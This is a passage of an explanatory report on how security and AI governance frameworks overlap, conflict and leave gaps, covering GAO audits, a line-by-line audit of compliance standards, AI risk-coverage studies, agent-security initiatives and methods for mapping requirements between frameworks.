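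Requirements are contradictory when no value satisfies all of them. Suppose a privacy law required the same state to delete the same logs after five years, so that *t* ≤ 5. The state could satisfy that law and SSA's minimum by keeping logs for three to five years, but it couldn't satisfy both the law and CMS's ten-year minimum. It would have to break one rule, obtain an exemption, or split its records so that the two rules no longer covered the same ones. None of the four rulebooks attaches such a deletion duty to its published log period, so this contradiction is hypothetical.

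The rules on failed logins come closer to contradicting each other. CMS required an account to lock after three failed attempts within 15 minutes, and the IRS after no more than three within 120 minutes. The FBI allowed up to five, and SSA required a limit of three to five. Three is the only number that satisfies all four agencies. Choosing a lower number to be safe would break SSA's rule, and if the IRS reduced its maximum to two, no number would work. The time limits do not conflict, because three failures within 15 minutes are also three failures within 120.

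Complying with every agency's rule sometimes takes a combination that no single agency required. CMS, the IRS and SSA required security training every year. The FBI required it only every two years, but also within six months of a person's assignment. An employer that trains everyone each January could leave a new employee untrained for longer than the FBI allowed. Training each person within six months of assignment and every year after that satisfies all four agencies.

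GAO published seven of the conflicts as examples, and an organization can comply with the rules in each of them in one of these ways. GAO didn't publish the others, so the number of real contradictions among the 390 is unknown. Some AI rules also look nested, such as the EU and California deadlines for reporting a death caused by an AI model, provided that both periods start at the same time.

### What the differences cost the states

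GAO also surveyed the states' chief information security officers in early 2019, and 50 of 55 states and territories replied. Of the 50, 38 saw at least moderate variation in the values that federal agencies set. Of the 46 who answered a question about the effects, 37 reported at least a moderate increase in staff hours, and 27 of those called it great or very great. One official wrote that dealing with the differences made it harder for the state to focus on securing its data. That would fit the earlier model of a team with a fixed budget, although one comment can't show that any control got worse.

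The assessments themselves take a lot of time. GAO asked each state for the average number of staff hours it spent on an assessment by each agency, and received 164 usable estimates. Of these, 97 were 301 hours or more, including 54 above 500. The IRS's assessments were generally the most demanding and SSA's the least. The estimates cover only the work from the notice of an assessment to the end of the on-site visit, so they leave out any repairs afterward. Twenty-four states also estimated their costs, which totaled $43.8 million to $67 million for at least 188 assessments over three years, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 per assessment.

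The survey can't show how many of those hours were duplication, because a single agency's assessment would also take time and GAO didn't ask how much of the second one repeated the first. The respondents also had an interest in lighter oversight. Of the 49 who said how long they had held the job, 16 had held it for less than a year, so some were presumably estimating costs from before they arrived. Still, more than half of those who answered rated each agency's assessments at least moderately effective.

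States' accounts of what they had to hand over are better evidence of repetition. Three security chiefs described answering similar questions from different agencies about locks, network settings and passwords, and three had sent several agencies documents about the same computer systems. Another state reported that assessors generally asked for the same items, so its staff had to reproduce the same response.

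The agencies disputed that they were inspecting the same things. FBI officials pointed out that criminal records must be logically separate from other data, and IRS officials had tried using other agencies' findings but found them unhelpful because they covered different systems. Both sides may be right. A second inspection of the doors and network probably finds little new in a shared state data center, but if the data sits on separate systems, it may be the only inspection those systems get.

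The exact values have probably changed since the 2020 study. Hinchman (2024), in *Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains*, told a Senate committee that agencies had carried out eight of that study's 12 recommendations, although wider efforts to harmonize federal security rules have made limited progress.

### Does 70% of federal reporting duplicate itself?

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) covers far more rules in much less detail. The auditors searched the Code of Federal Regulations for ten phrases, such as "cyber incident reporting", and added rules from earlier government work and public comments. They found 117 regulations in force from 37 agencies. They then checked whether each regulation required companies to send a federal agency any of three things: reports of security incidents, security plans or other technical information, or the results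 of reviews and audits.

Eighty of the 117 rules, or about 70%, required at least one of the following: incident reports (48 rules), plans or other technical information (52), and reviews or audits (25). These counts add up to more than 80 because some rules required more than one type.

GAO found that 80 rules require some kind of report, and called these requirements "potentially duplicative" because other rules require the same kind. There are only three kinds, each required by at least 25 rules, so every rule that requires a report shares a kind with another. The count would be the same even if no company fell under two of these rules. The only reason the remaining 37 rules didn't get the label is that they required none of these reports. GAO did not find that most of the rules are duplicative, though that is the common reading of its figures. CyberScoop's article is titled *Most federal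 cybersecurity reporting rules are duplicative, study finds*, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that about 70% of the regulations "contain redundant reporting requirements".

GAO's summary page may have encouraged the misreading. It says that 80 regulations "had the same kind of reporting requirement as another regulation", which is true but easy to mistake for a finding about repeated work.

Rules of the same type can have little in common. Eight of the 80 rules on the list come from the Food and Drug Administration, and each covers a different group of medical devices, such as eye devices or blood-testing equipment. A company that makes only eye devices has no reason to file under the blood-testing rule. Four of the financial sector's 15 rules on incident reports cover different kinds of institution in the derivatives market, including clearing houses and trading platforms. One of the seven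 transport rules that require plans is a set of safety standards for a single high-speed railway in Texas.

Other entries are much more likely to be duplicates. A technology contractor working for the departments of Commerce, Defense, Education, State and Transportation may have to give each of them evidence of a security review. If all five contracts rely on the same systems, one review could probably serve them all. Similarly, a bank may have to report the same attack to its regulator and, under a rule still pending in July 2026, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

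Measuring actual duplication would require finding companies that fall under both rules, checking that the same event triggers both reports, and comparing what the reports contain and how agencies use them. GAO describes its results as a starting point for harmonization and warns that another team might sort some rules differently. The real amount of repeated reporting could be smaller than the study suggests, but it could also be larger, because GAO left out state laws and documents that companies provide only on request.

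### What can go wrong under perfect compliance

Both GAO studies compare rules with other rules, so they would miss a risk that every rulebook omits. In *Compliance Cautions*, a 2020 conference paper, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for such risks directly by asking what could still go wrong if an organization did everything a standard required and nothing more.

The researchers chose three American standards: the IRS rules for tax information (also one of GAO's four rulebooks), the payment card industry's security standard, and one of the standards that protect the electric grid. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in security read the IRS rules line by line. Each independently recorded any requirement that could leave an organization insecure if its staff followed it to the letter. Smaller teams from the same group then read the other two standards. The researchers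 kept a concern only if everyone on the team agreed with it, and rated its risk by how likely and how harmful the problem would be.

Reading standards this literally seems fair because, although NIST told the researchers that nobody had meant them as checklists, all four of the compliance experts who later reviewed the findings had seen auditors use them that way.

The researchers found 148 concerns, which they sorted into four root causes:

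- Under-defined processes (76 concerns) leave out steps that security depends on. The grid standard required companies to install software patches but not to try them on a test system first, so a faulty patch could shut down equipment that supplies a hospital.
- Data vulnerabilities (45) would expose sensitive information. The IRS rules on restoring backups after an attack didn't require anyone to check that the backup was clean, so staff could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data.
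- Ambiguous specifications (24) allow both safe and unsafe readings. The card standard required companies to fix weaknesses that a simulated attack had revealed, but gave no deadline and didn't say who was responsible.
- Unenforceable controls (3) can't work as written. The IRS rules called for guards and badge readers wherever people handled tax data, which is hard to arrange in an employee's home.

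More than half of the concerns were about missing steps. A comparison that checks only whether each text covers backups or patches would show no gaps in these standards.

Some requirements discouraged good security. The card standard added audit checks for companies that had installed automated monitoring, so companies without it faced fewer checks. The IRS rules made people change their passwords at set intervals, which tends to make them write the new ones down. The advice to follow the strictest value therefore also has limits, because an organization that adopted the shortest password lifetime in any of its rulebooks could end up less secure than if it had ignored all of the rulebooks.

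The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict, and researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as high. *How to Hack Compliance*, by Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, explains that each researcher gave each control a 1 for a concern or a 0 for none. The result was 0.815 for the IRS rules, so the team disagreed less than a fifth as often as chance would predict. The other two standards scored 0.801 and 0.797. The two papers assign these scores to opposite standards, but the scores are too close for that to matter.

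High agreement shows that the researchers applied the test fairly consistently, but six people with similar training could all worry about the same harmless sentence. To check whether the test finds real dangers, the researchers consulted the four outside experts. Two worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, one represented a member of the council that runs the card standard, and one had helped write many of the grid standards. To save the experts' time, the researchers sent them 49 of the 148 concerns. A concern counted as confirmed if the expert had seen the problem in practice, and as plausible if the expert hadn't but thought it could occur elsewhere.

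| | IRS rules | Card standard | Grid standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in the text | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |
| Concerns found | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| Rated high or extremely high risk | 15 | 8 | 5 | 28 |
| Reviewed by experts | 20 | 20 | 9 | 49 |
| Confirmed | 17 | 18 | 1 | 36 |
| Plausible | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The experts confirmed 36 concerns in total, 35 of 40 for the IRS and card standards but only one of nine for the grid standard. The grid expert explained that the standard belongs to a family of documents that help protect the same equipment. The researchers had deliberately read it alone. Some of its 21 concerns may therefore be gaps in one text that another document in the family fills, and these wouldn't be gaps for a company that has to follow the whole family.

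The experts' confirmation rate of about three-quarters also may not hold for the 99 concerns they never saw, because the researchers favored the most serious ones when choosing what to show them. Of the 49 concerns the experts reviewed, 25 were rated high or extremely high risk, compared with 28 of the full 148. Each standard had only one or two expert reviewers, so a different reviewer could have changed the results a good deal. Still, the experts worked with these standards for a living, which Stevens and colleagues reasonably thought would make them slow to find fault.

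### One rulebook with both problems

Both the 2020 GAO study and the audit by Stevens and colleagues examined the IRS rules. Together they show that one document can repeat other agencies' requirements and still leave gaps. GAO found only five requirements in the IRS rules that the other three agencies lacked, and 131 for which another agency had set a different value. A state that follows all four agencies' rules therefore repeats much of the same work. Yet Stevens and colleagues found 81 concerns in the IRS publication and considered it the weakest of the three standards they audited. The two studies used different tests, so their figures can't be added together.

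About half of the 81 concerns were in a single section, which the IRS had copied from older versions of the NIST catalog. GAO treated a departure from NIST's guidance as a shortcoming, and by that measure the IRS did well, since only 10% of its requirements fell short. Rules drawn from a common source are easier to reconcile, but they also share its omissions. NIST had revised its catalog twice since the versions that the IRS copied, but each agency that borrows the text has to update its own copy.

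Fixing such an omission can be hard. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to tell the IRS what they had found, but received only automated replies. They had more success with the card industry, whose next draft extended its protections from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network.

Comparing the texts of rules doesn't show what organizations do in practice, which can be better or worse than the text. One concern about the IRS rules was that they failed to protect the names of a taxpayer's relatives. The two New York experts rejected this concern because the city always encrypts entire tax records, but the rules didn't require that, so another organization could comply and leave the names exposed. By contrast, a card-industry assessor told the researchers that companies often put off fixing known weaknesses and then assign one or two people to the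 job for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Auditors had certified the retailer Target under the card standard two months before its 2013 data breach.

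## Comparing the texts of AI frameworks

AI frameworks are harder to compare than security rules. Few draw on a common source such as NIST's catalog, so a reader can't match them control by control. Researchers have mostly counted how many texts mention a particular risk or call for a particular kind of document. These counts show which subjects attract the most rules. They can also suggest gaps, but an older law may already cover a risk that few AI texts mention, and a risk may appear in hundreds of texts without any real control to address it.

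### Which risks the texts mention

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that sorts AI risks into 24 types, classified about 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An AI model read each document and scored its treatment of each risk. A risk got a 1 if the document didn't mention it, a 2 for a brief mention, and a 3 for a clear description of measures against it, usually at least a paragraph long. These are the five risks that appeared in the most documents and the five that appeared in the fewest:

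| Most documents | Fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting) |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

"Governance failure" probably doesn't belong in the table. Under the scoring rules, a document that sets up a committee counts only if it explains how such arrangements might fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the model interpreted this category too poorly for its ranking to be reliable. The group also found that the model tended to report coverage wherever a document used governance language, which would inflate other categories too.

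CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* chose its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents could easily contain no passage on a rare subject such as multi-agent risk, so the trial provides the least evidence about how well the model handles the lowest-ranked categories.

Most of the documents are American, federal and only proposed, so the ranking mainly shows what American legislators and officials write about. It also gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a law in force.

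In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) applied the same classification to 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. They separated breadth (the share of documents that mention a risk) from depth (the share of those documents that score a 3). Depth was below half for nearly every risk. Most documents that mention a risk spend no more than a few sentences on it and describe no specific measure, so the texts overlap much less in what they require than in what they discuss. A company covered by ten documents that mention model security might find a usable instruction in only two or three.

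### Comparing coverage with expert worries

Hung and colleagues also checked whether the federal documents concentrate on the sectors that experts consider vulnerable. In a separate study in late 2025, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each of 14 sectors was to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Finance and healthcare got high ratings but relatively little coverage in the documents. Public administration, national security, information and scientific services got the most coverage.

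To rank the mismatches, the researchers converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and subtracted the sector's share of the documents on that risk:

divergence = (rating − 1) / 4 − share

Suppose experts rate finance 4 for privacy risks, which converts to 0.75, and 20% of the federal documents that mention privacy also mention finance. The divergence is 0.75 − 0.20, or 0.55. It would fall to zero only if three-quarters of those documents mentioned finance. Every other sector rated 4 would need the same share. Most documents deal with only a few sectors, so almost every sector looks neglected on this measure. Hung and colleagues point this out and use the scores only to rank sectors.

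A second version of the score accounts for depth by replacing the share with the geometric mean of the share and an adjusted depth, which runs from 0.1 when no document gives details to 1 when they all do. In the same example, the divergence is about 0.61 if none of the documents on privacy in finance describes real measures, and about 0.42 if half of them do. This improves on counting mentions, but it still gives a proposal the same weight as a law.

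The result for finance is weak evidence of a gap. AGORA usually leaves out laws that apply to everyone, and banks had to check their statistical models long before anyone wrote rules for AI. Legislators may have produced few AI documents for finance partly because bank supervisors already had authority to act. Hung and colleagues also warn that their scores don't show that any sector lacks adequate rules.

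### What the rules require

Digital Policy Alert (2024) compared 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and found 744 requirements of 74 types. More than half concerned either compliance and transparency or design and testing. Only three types appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third of the types appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

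The implications of that last figure depend on where a company sells its products. If only one jurisdiction requires outside testing, a company that sells only in the other six doesn't have to do any, which may leave a gap for its customers. A developer that sells in all seven has to meet every type of requirement that applies to its products, so the variety adds coverage as well as work.

Digital Policy Alert also looked at how the rulebooks implement the five AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Rules on compliance and transparency serve all five principles, while rules on labor, competition and intellectual property each serve only one.

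AI laws can rely on older laws to cover labor and intellectual property. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents, including the EU code of practice. Under the code's copyright chapter, developers should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, much of which is in directives from 2001 and 2019. A count of AI-specific copyright requirements would miss most of the duties under that law.

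The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) counted 831 proposed safeguards in 13 documents. The researchers reached this total after checking the list by hand, because the AI assistants they used had missed some safeguards, merged others and invented a few. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 safeguards and risk management for 125, together 30% of the total.

Both labels are very broad. Testing and auditing includes outside audits, standard benchmarks, rewards for people who report flaws, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Risk management ranges from reviewing a developer's whole safety policy to asking more questions before buying an AI tool. The researchers worry that an organization could do almost anything and claim to be managing risk. Two frameworks that require "risk management" might therefore look like duplicates but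 demand quite different work.

Measures to align models with human goals and values were rare, even though most of the 13 documents are aimed at developers of the most advanced AI. The researchers stress that how often a measure appears doesn't show how important it is. One likely reason alignment measures are rare is that a framework can require a company to run a test or appoint a committee, but nobody has a reliable alignment method that it could require. If so, another framework wouldn't fill this gap, though research funding might.

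The 13 documents are also a mixed group. They include an expert survey, a draft of the EU code, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Many of the safeguards aren't linked to any particular risk, so readers can't tell from the list which risks have no safeguard.

### Seven groups working on agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, have quickly gone from a neglected subject to a crowded one. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list of risks for use in audits, compares its categories with 18 other frameworks and taxonomies. It finds that bias, privacy and security have the broadest coverage, while agents are covered only by frameworks written specifically for them. Even the broad coverage may be incomplete, because the comparison counts a whole category as covered if one subtopic closely matches.

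Several groups are now trying to write the missing rules at the same time. Zenity's *Coalition Chaos* (2026) covers 18 AI security initiatives, at least six of which began between April and August 2026. Seven of the 18 work on agent security, and seven on model and system security. Six of the seven agent projects, including one at NIST, are separately working out how an agent should prove its identity and what it should be allowed to do, and no working group connects them. China's standards committee runs the seventh, with Chinese companies and research institutes as its drafters.

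Zenity worries that the groups will settle on incompatible standards. An agent built to one standard might then be unable to identify itself to a system built to another, and companies would have to support both. The conflict would resemble those between the federal security rulebooks, but it is cheaper to prevent now than to fix after companies have built products around each standard.

The overlap could still be useful if the groups found different weaknesses, but they may not be very independent. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives and Anthropic in eight, so the same company's assumptions could end up in several standards. Shared members could also make coordination easier by carrying information between groups. One exception to this pattern is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 participating companies but excludes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

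Duplication is clearer in the sharing of information about attacks. Two organizations use the name AI-ISAC, in which ISAC stands for "information sharing and analysis center". One is a nonprofit already in operation, and the other is a federal project that hasn't started. The existing center for the information technology industry has argued that a new one would be unnecessary duplication. A company could reasonably be unsure which of the three to contact about an attack.

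Zenity also counts only two or three initiatives on catastrophic risk. This is weak evidence that the subject is neglected, because the sample consists of security initiatives and omits the main texts on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53 and AI companies' own safety policies. Zenity sells security for AI agents, which may have influenced which subjects its author examined most closely. Some of the 18 initiatives had not yet produced anything, so the seven projects on agents may not all become standards.

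Many new documents address AI agents, but few cover multi-agent risks. Most of the new work concerns whether a single agent is secure and has the right permissions. Two agents that meet both conditions can still cause harm together, for example by bidding against each other until the price far exceeds the item's value.

### Eight frameworks that ask for documents

Documentation is one of the most common demands in AI frameworks. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compares what eight frameworks ask developers of large general-purpose models to document. The eight include the EU AI Act, the AI RMF with its generative AI profile, and commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The most common documents are technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports.

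Most of the frameworks give little detail about what these documents should contain. For now, this probably helps companies, because one well-written technical document can satisfy several vague requests. Duplication may come later, when each authority publishes its own template with its own headings and definitions. Partnership on AI therefore recommends agreeing early on the form and contents of the main documents.

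The frameworks also differ in which models they cover. The EU Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, while a 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations fell between the two thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶, so the difference remains. A developer has no duties for such a model under SB 53, but has to meet the Act's requirements for systemic-risk models if it sells the model in the EU.

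Counting eight frameworks also overstates how much a company had to do. Partnership on AI classified the EU Act as binding, the executive order as partly binding and most of the others as voluntary. Another of the eight, a Council of Europe convention, binds the countries that ratify it. Now that the executive order is no longer in force, the EU Act is the only one of the eight that directly binds developers.

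### Judging a text by a purpose it didn't have

Stevens and colleagues audited security standards line by line, and *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies much the same method to three AI texts: the AI RMF, a data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Five researchers found 136 concerns, which four industry experts then reviewed.

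The study scores each concern for likelihood (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4), then uses those scores to calculate how much of a text's total risk comes from each root cause. For ALTAI, processes that lacked necessary steps accounted for about a third of the total risk. The researchers agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.90 for the three texts).

The study reports that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. Both are percentages of the problems that the researchers found in the text, so neither measures the proportion of all threats to AI systems that a framework covers. A framework with five serious concerns, four of them unresolved, would score worse than one with 50 serious concerns, 25 of them unresolved.

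The choice of texts is a more basic problem. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect people's data rights, and ALTAI is meant to help organizations judge whether their AI is trustworthy in a broad ethical sense. Neither was designed as a security standard, so it isn't very surprising that they have security gaps. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and say the frameworks may well succeed at their original purposes. They defend the test on the grounds that many organizations use these texts as security guides.

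If organizations do that, the gaps are real for them. A company that completed ALTAI and did nothing else about security could be badly exposed. But a company that also follows a security standard might have no gap. The grid standard that Stevens and colleagues audited similarly relied on other documents in its family. To tell these cases apart, the study would need to examine all the frameworks that a typical company uses. The study's criticism fits the AI RMF better, because that framework lists security among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, although it leaves the technical controls to other documents.

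### Frontier safety frameworks and general standards

The clearest division of labor in AI frameworks is between frontier safety frameworks and the general standards that any organization can use:

| | Frontier safety frameworks | General standards |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Discrimination, privacy and sound management |
| Systems covered | A developer's most capable models | Most AI that an organization builds or uses |
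| What prompts action | A model reaches a danger threshold | Planned assessments and reviews |
| Typical response | Stronger safeguards, or no release | A recorded decision on how to treat the risk |

A model developer's frontier policy probably doesn't cover a recruiter's AI tool that rejects older applicants, while a general standard may require somebody to check the tool for bias. Frontier policies may instead require checking whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, which general standards probably don't cover. A company that needs to control both risks wouldn't be duplicating work by following both kinds of framework.

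The two kinds of framework partly overlap in the risks they cover. NIST's generative AI profile lists help with chemical and biological weapons as a risk, and the EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public safety. Both kinds also call for some of the same supporting work, such as security, incident reports and records of tests. Duplication is more likely in this work than in the tests for dangerous capabilities.

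The EU code's safety chapter is close to a frontier safety framework in legal form. As Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it, a developer that signs must identify systemic risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, and give independent evaluators access to the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. A developer could use the policy it publishes under SB 53 for both authorities, and sending the AI Office a fuller version would take little extra work.

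Two developers can follow the same chapter and still accept different levels of risk, because each sets its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable. Kyrychenko and colleagues complain more generally that AI rules specify the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little guidance on how to carry it out. A table comparing company policies might therefore show a tick for "biological weapons threshold" in every row, even if one company would stop a release that another would approve. A useful comparison has to include each company's thresholds and the evidence that would show a model had crossed them.

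### When few mentions indicate a gap

Suppose 20 documents advise developers to "consider" the danger that a model will help attackers, and one law forbids releasing a model until an outside laboratory has tested it for that danger. Counting mentions would give the advice 20 times the weight of the law, although the law probably does more to reduce the danger. A risk may also look well covered because it appears in hundreds of bills, none of which passed.

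General law complicates the count further. The five risks that the MIT classification found in the fewest documents vary a good deal in how much older law already covers them:

| Rarely mentioned risk | Older law that may apply | What it probably leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | Permits and pollution limits for data centers and power plants | Disclosure of the energy that each model uses |
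| Power centralization | Competition law | Power that a company or government gains lawfully |
| Devaluation of human effort | Employment and copyright law | Falling demand for people's work |
| Multi-agent risks | Liability for harm, after it occurs | Tests of how systems from different developers interact |
| AI welfare and rights | None that clearly applies | Almost everything, if AI systems have interests |

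The small number of AI documents on environmental harm is poor evidence of a gap, since a data center's generators need permits whether or not it runs AI. Adding an AI rule could even duplicate existing requirements. Kyrychenko and colleagues point to the same problem in Europe, where one decision by an AI system can break several laws and expose a company to a penalty under each. The added penalties may deter some companies, but they don't give the person harmed a new kind of protection if an older law already prohibited the decision.

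Multi-agent risk is more likely to be a real gap. Liability law can help decide who pays after an accident, but it doesn't require anyone to look for the problem beforehand. Each developer can test its own agent thoroughly and meet every applicable requirement without ever running it alongside a competitor's agent. The customer who connects the two agents may be the first person to see how they behave together, and few frameworks include testing requirements for that customer.

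## How frameworks are mapped to one another, and how reliable the mappings are

Like researchers, companies compare frameworks, but they do so to avoid duplicating work. If a new law requires something that a company already does under an older standard, the company can reuse the same control and records. Compliance staff find these overlaps with a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another.

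A crosswalk that misses a real match makes the company do the same work twice. A false match is usually worse, because the company may believe an existing control covers a requirement of the new law and fail to meet it. False matches are also harder to discover, since staff have little reason to recheck a requirement that the crosswalk marks as done.

### Comparing two requirements

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for building these tables. The method was designed for security and privacy, but it should work for other subjects.

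The mapper first states who will use the table and why, which parts of each text it matches, in which direction, and how complete it will be. Loose matches are acceptable in a table that engineers use to find further reading, but they would be dangerous in one that an auditor uses to decide which tests to skip.

The next decision is how much to record about each match. The simplest tables list only pairs of related requirements. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a table that matches a standard's control on "identity governance" to NIST's control on account management. The table doesn't show whether the two are equivalent, one is part of the other, or one has to come first, so users still have to read both texts.

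A more informative table uses five relations from set theory. The mapper treats each requirement as a set of things to do and compares the two sets. Suppose a company already meets requirement A and wants to know how much of requirement B that covers:

| Relation | Meaning | How much of B the company has done |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Same content, perhaps in different words | All |
| A contains B | A asks for everything in B and more | All |
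| A falls within B | B asks for everything in A and more | Part |
| A intersects with B | They share something, and each asks for something extra | Part |
| No relationship | They share nothing | None |

A company that has met requirement A can skip work on requirement B only if A equals or contains B. If A contains B, a company that has met only B still has work to do on A, so a table that correctly maps A to B can mislead someone who uses it to go from B to A.

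The mapper also records whether the comparison is about wording, meaning or results. NIST's cybersecurity framework includes a requirement to manage credentials for devices, users and processes, while its privacy framework uses "individuals" instead of "users". The two requirements intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both texts use the two words for the same people. Experts who understand both requirements could therefore record different relations. This is partly why Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to write down their reasons and have other experts review a sample early on.

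### Matches that don't carry over

Matching every pair among six frameworks takes 15 tables. Matching each of the six to one central list takes only six, and the difference grows quickly as frameworks are added. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) reports that the Secure Controls Framework, one such central list, links more than 200 laws and frameworks to more than 1,500 controls. Matching every pair among 200 frameworks would take 19,900 tables. Reusing existing matches would reduce this work, but it assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.

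This can fail completely. Suppose three requirements cover these tasks:

- A = {1, 2}: train staff, and limit who can copy model weights.
- B = {2, 3}: limit who can copy model weights, and log every copy.
- C = {3, 4}: log every copy, and report thefts to a regulator.

Frameworks A and B share task 2, and B and C share task 3, but A and C share no tasks. A company that meets A and follows the mappings from A to B and from B to C would believe it had done part of C, even though it keeps no log and has no procedure for reporting a theft.

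Central lists have the same problem when their entries are broad. A requirement to test for bias and a requirement to plan for shutting down a model both fall within "manage AI risks", but meeting one doesn't help meet the other. Some chains of mappings do hold, since if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. But a table that labels pairs only as "related" doesn't show which chains hold. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that a relationship stays the same from one pair to the next, because mappers work from different purposes and assumptions.

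Many chains of mappings also can't be checked because their data is incomplete. In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wanted to connect MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, to a list of 73 tasks for securing software supply chains. They found 125 routes through existing crosswalks, but only 17 had data that they could follow from one end to the other.

### Building a common control set

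A common control set goes a step further than a crosswalk by replacing the matched requirements with one internal control. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, built one for transport systems that use AI, such as traffic signals that respond to road conditions. They combined ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the AI RMF in five steps:

1. They split the texts into 154 separate obligations, 55 from the ISO standard, 37 from the Act and 62 from the AI RMF. They left out some others, including eight in the Act that mainly concern outside bodies and official procedures.
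2. They labeled each obligation by subject, type of action, the evidence it needs and who is responsible.
3. They compared obligations with similar labels. Two could merge only if they required the same action on the same thing, such as keeping a risk register. The team also asked whether one record would prove both, and whether meeting one always meant meeting the other.
4. They wrote one control for each group. If one obligation was stricter, the control adopted it. If neither covered the other, the control required both.
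5. They linked each control to the records that would prove it.

The labels save work, because comparing every obligation with every one in the other two texts would mean judging 7,739 pairs.

All three texts require a risk assessment, for example, but the Act requires it to continue throughout a system's life, so the merged control does too. Human oversight was harder to merge. The Act specifies how people must be able to intervene, while the ISO standard requires companies to manage oversight and document how they do so. A company could meet either requirement without meeting the other, so the merged oversight controls include both.

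In NIST's method, a more demanding requirement is a larger set because it contains more tasks. Butt and colleagues instead compare the sets of ways to comply, so a more demanding requirement is a smaller set because fewer approaches satisfy it. Both conventions make sense, but anyone who combined the two kinds of table without noticing the difference would get the relations backwards.

The process produced 12 controls and 20 records, compared with the 37 documents the team counted for separate compliance. That is 46% fewer documents, but the work may not fall by as much, because a merged document has to contain everything the separate ones did. One control combines 18 documentation obligations.

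Software then followed every link and confirmed that each of the 154 obligations led to a control. This check finds missing links but not wrong ones. ISO/IEC 42001 numbers its nine groups of controls A.2 to A.10, yet the finished catalog cites A.15 for human oversight and A.18 for suppliers, so some links appear to lead to parts of the standard that don't exist. Butt and colleagues haven't yet measured whether independent reviewers would label the obligations the same way, but they plan to.

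Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, started from risks instead of rules. They work for Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software. They described 50 ways AI could cause harm, sorted them into 15 types, and wrote more than 100 controls against them. They then merged the controls into 41. On average, each addresses about four of the 50 risks.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested their list of controls by mapping it to one law, Colorado's AI Act, and found that it covered 13 of the law's 14 requirements. (Elsewhere, the paper counts 12 requirements.) The list did not cover the requirement that companies using high-risk AI disclose any discrimination they discover, so they added a general control for responding to incidents, which brought the total to 42. The test was worthwhile because it found a real omission, but a list that has just been amended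 to fit one law may not fit the next one as well.

The other checks were mostly internal. Six colleagues commented on the risks, seven reviewed the instructions for carrying out the controls, and the language model Claude was used to look for gaps in the matches. Nobody measured how much any control reduces a risk, and no outsider assessed whether a company using the controls would comply with the law.

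The 42 controls can serve so many purposes partly because some are very broad. One is "Establish frontier AI safety framework", which two developers could both mark as done with very different danger thresholds. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some of their controls cover whole fields of expertise and need more specific tasks for each use. A company that didn't define those tasks would have a short list of controls but little idea of what it had controlled.

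### What a coverage score leaves out

Organizations often want a mapping summed up as a percentage. Saxton (2026), in *EU AI Act*, matched 31 items from the Act to a set of controls for organizations that adopt AI, which Saxton also wrote. The controls meet 17 items directly and 13 partly, and one item is deliberately out of scope. The same mapping can produce very different scores:

| How to count | Calculation | Coverage |
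|---|---|---|
| Direct matches only | 17 / 31 | 55% |
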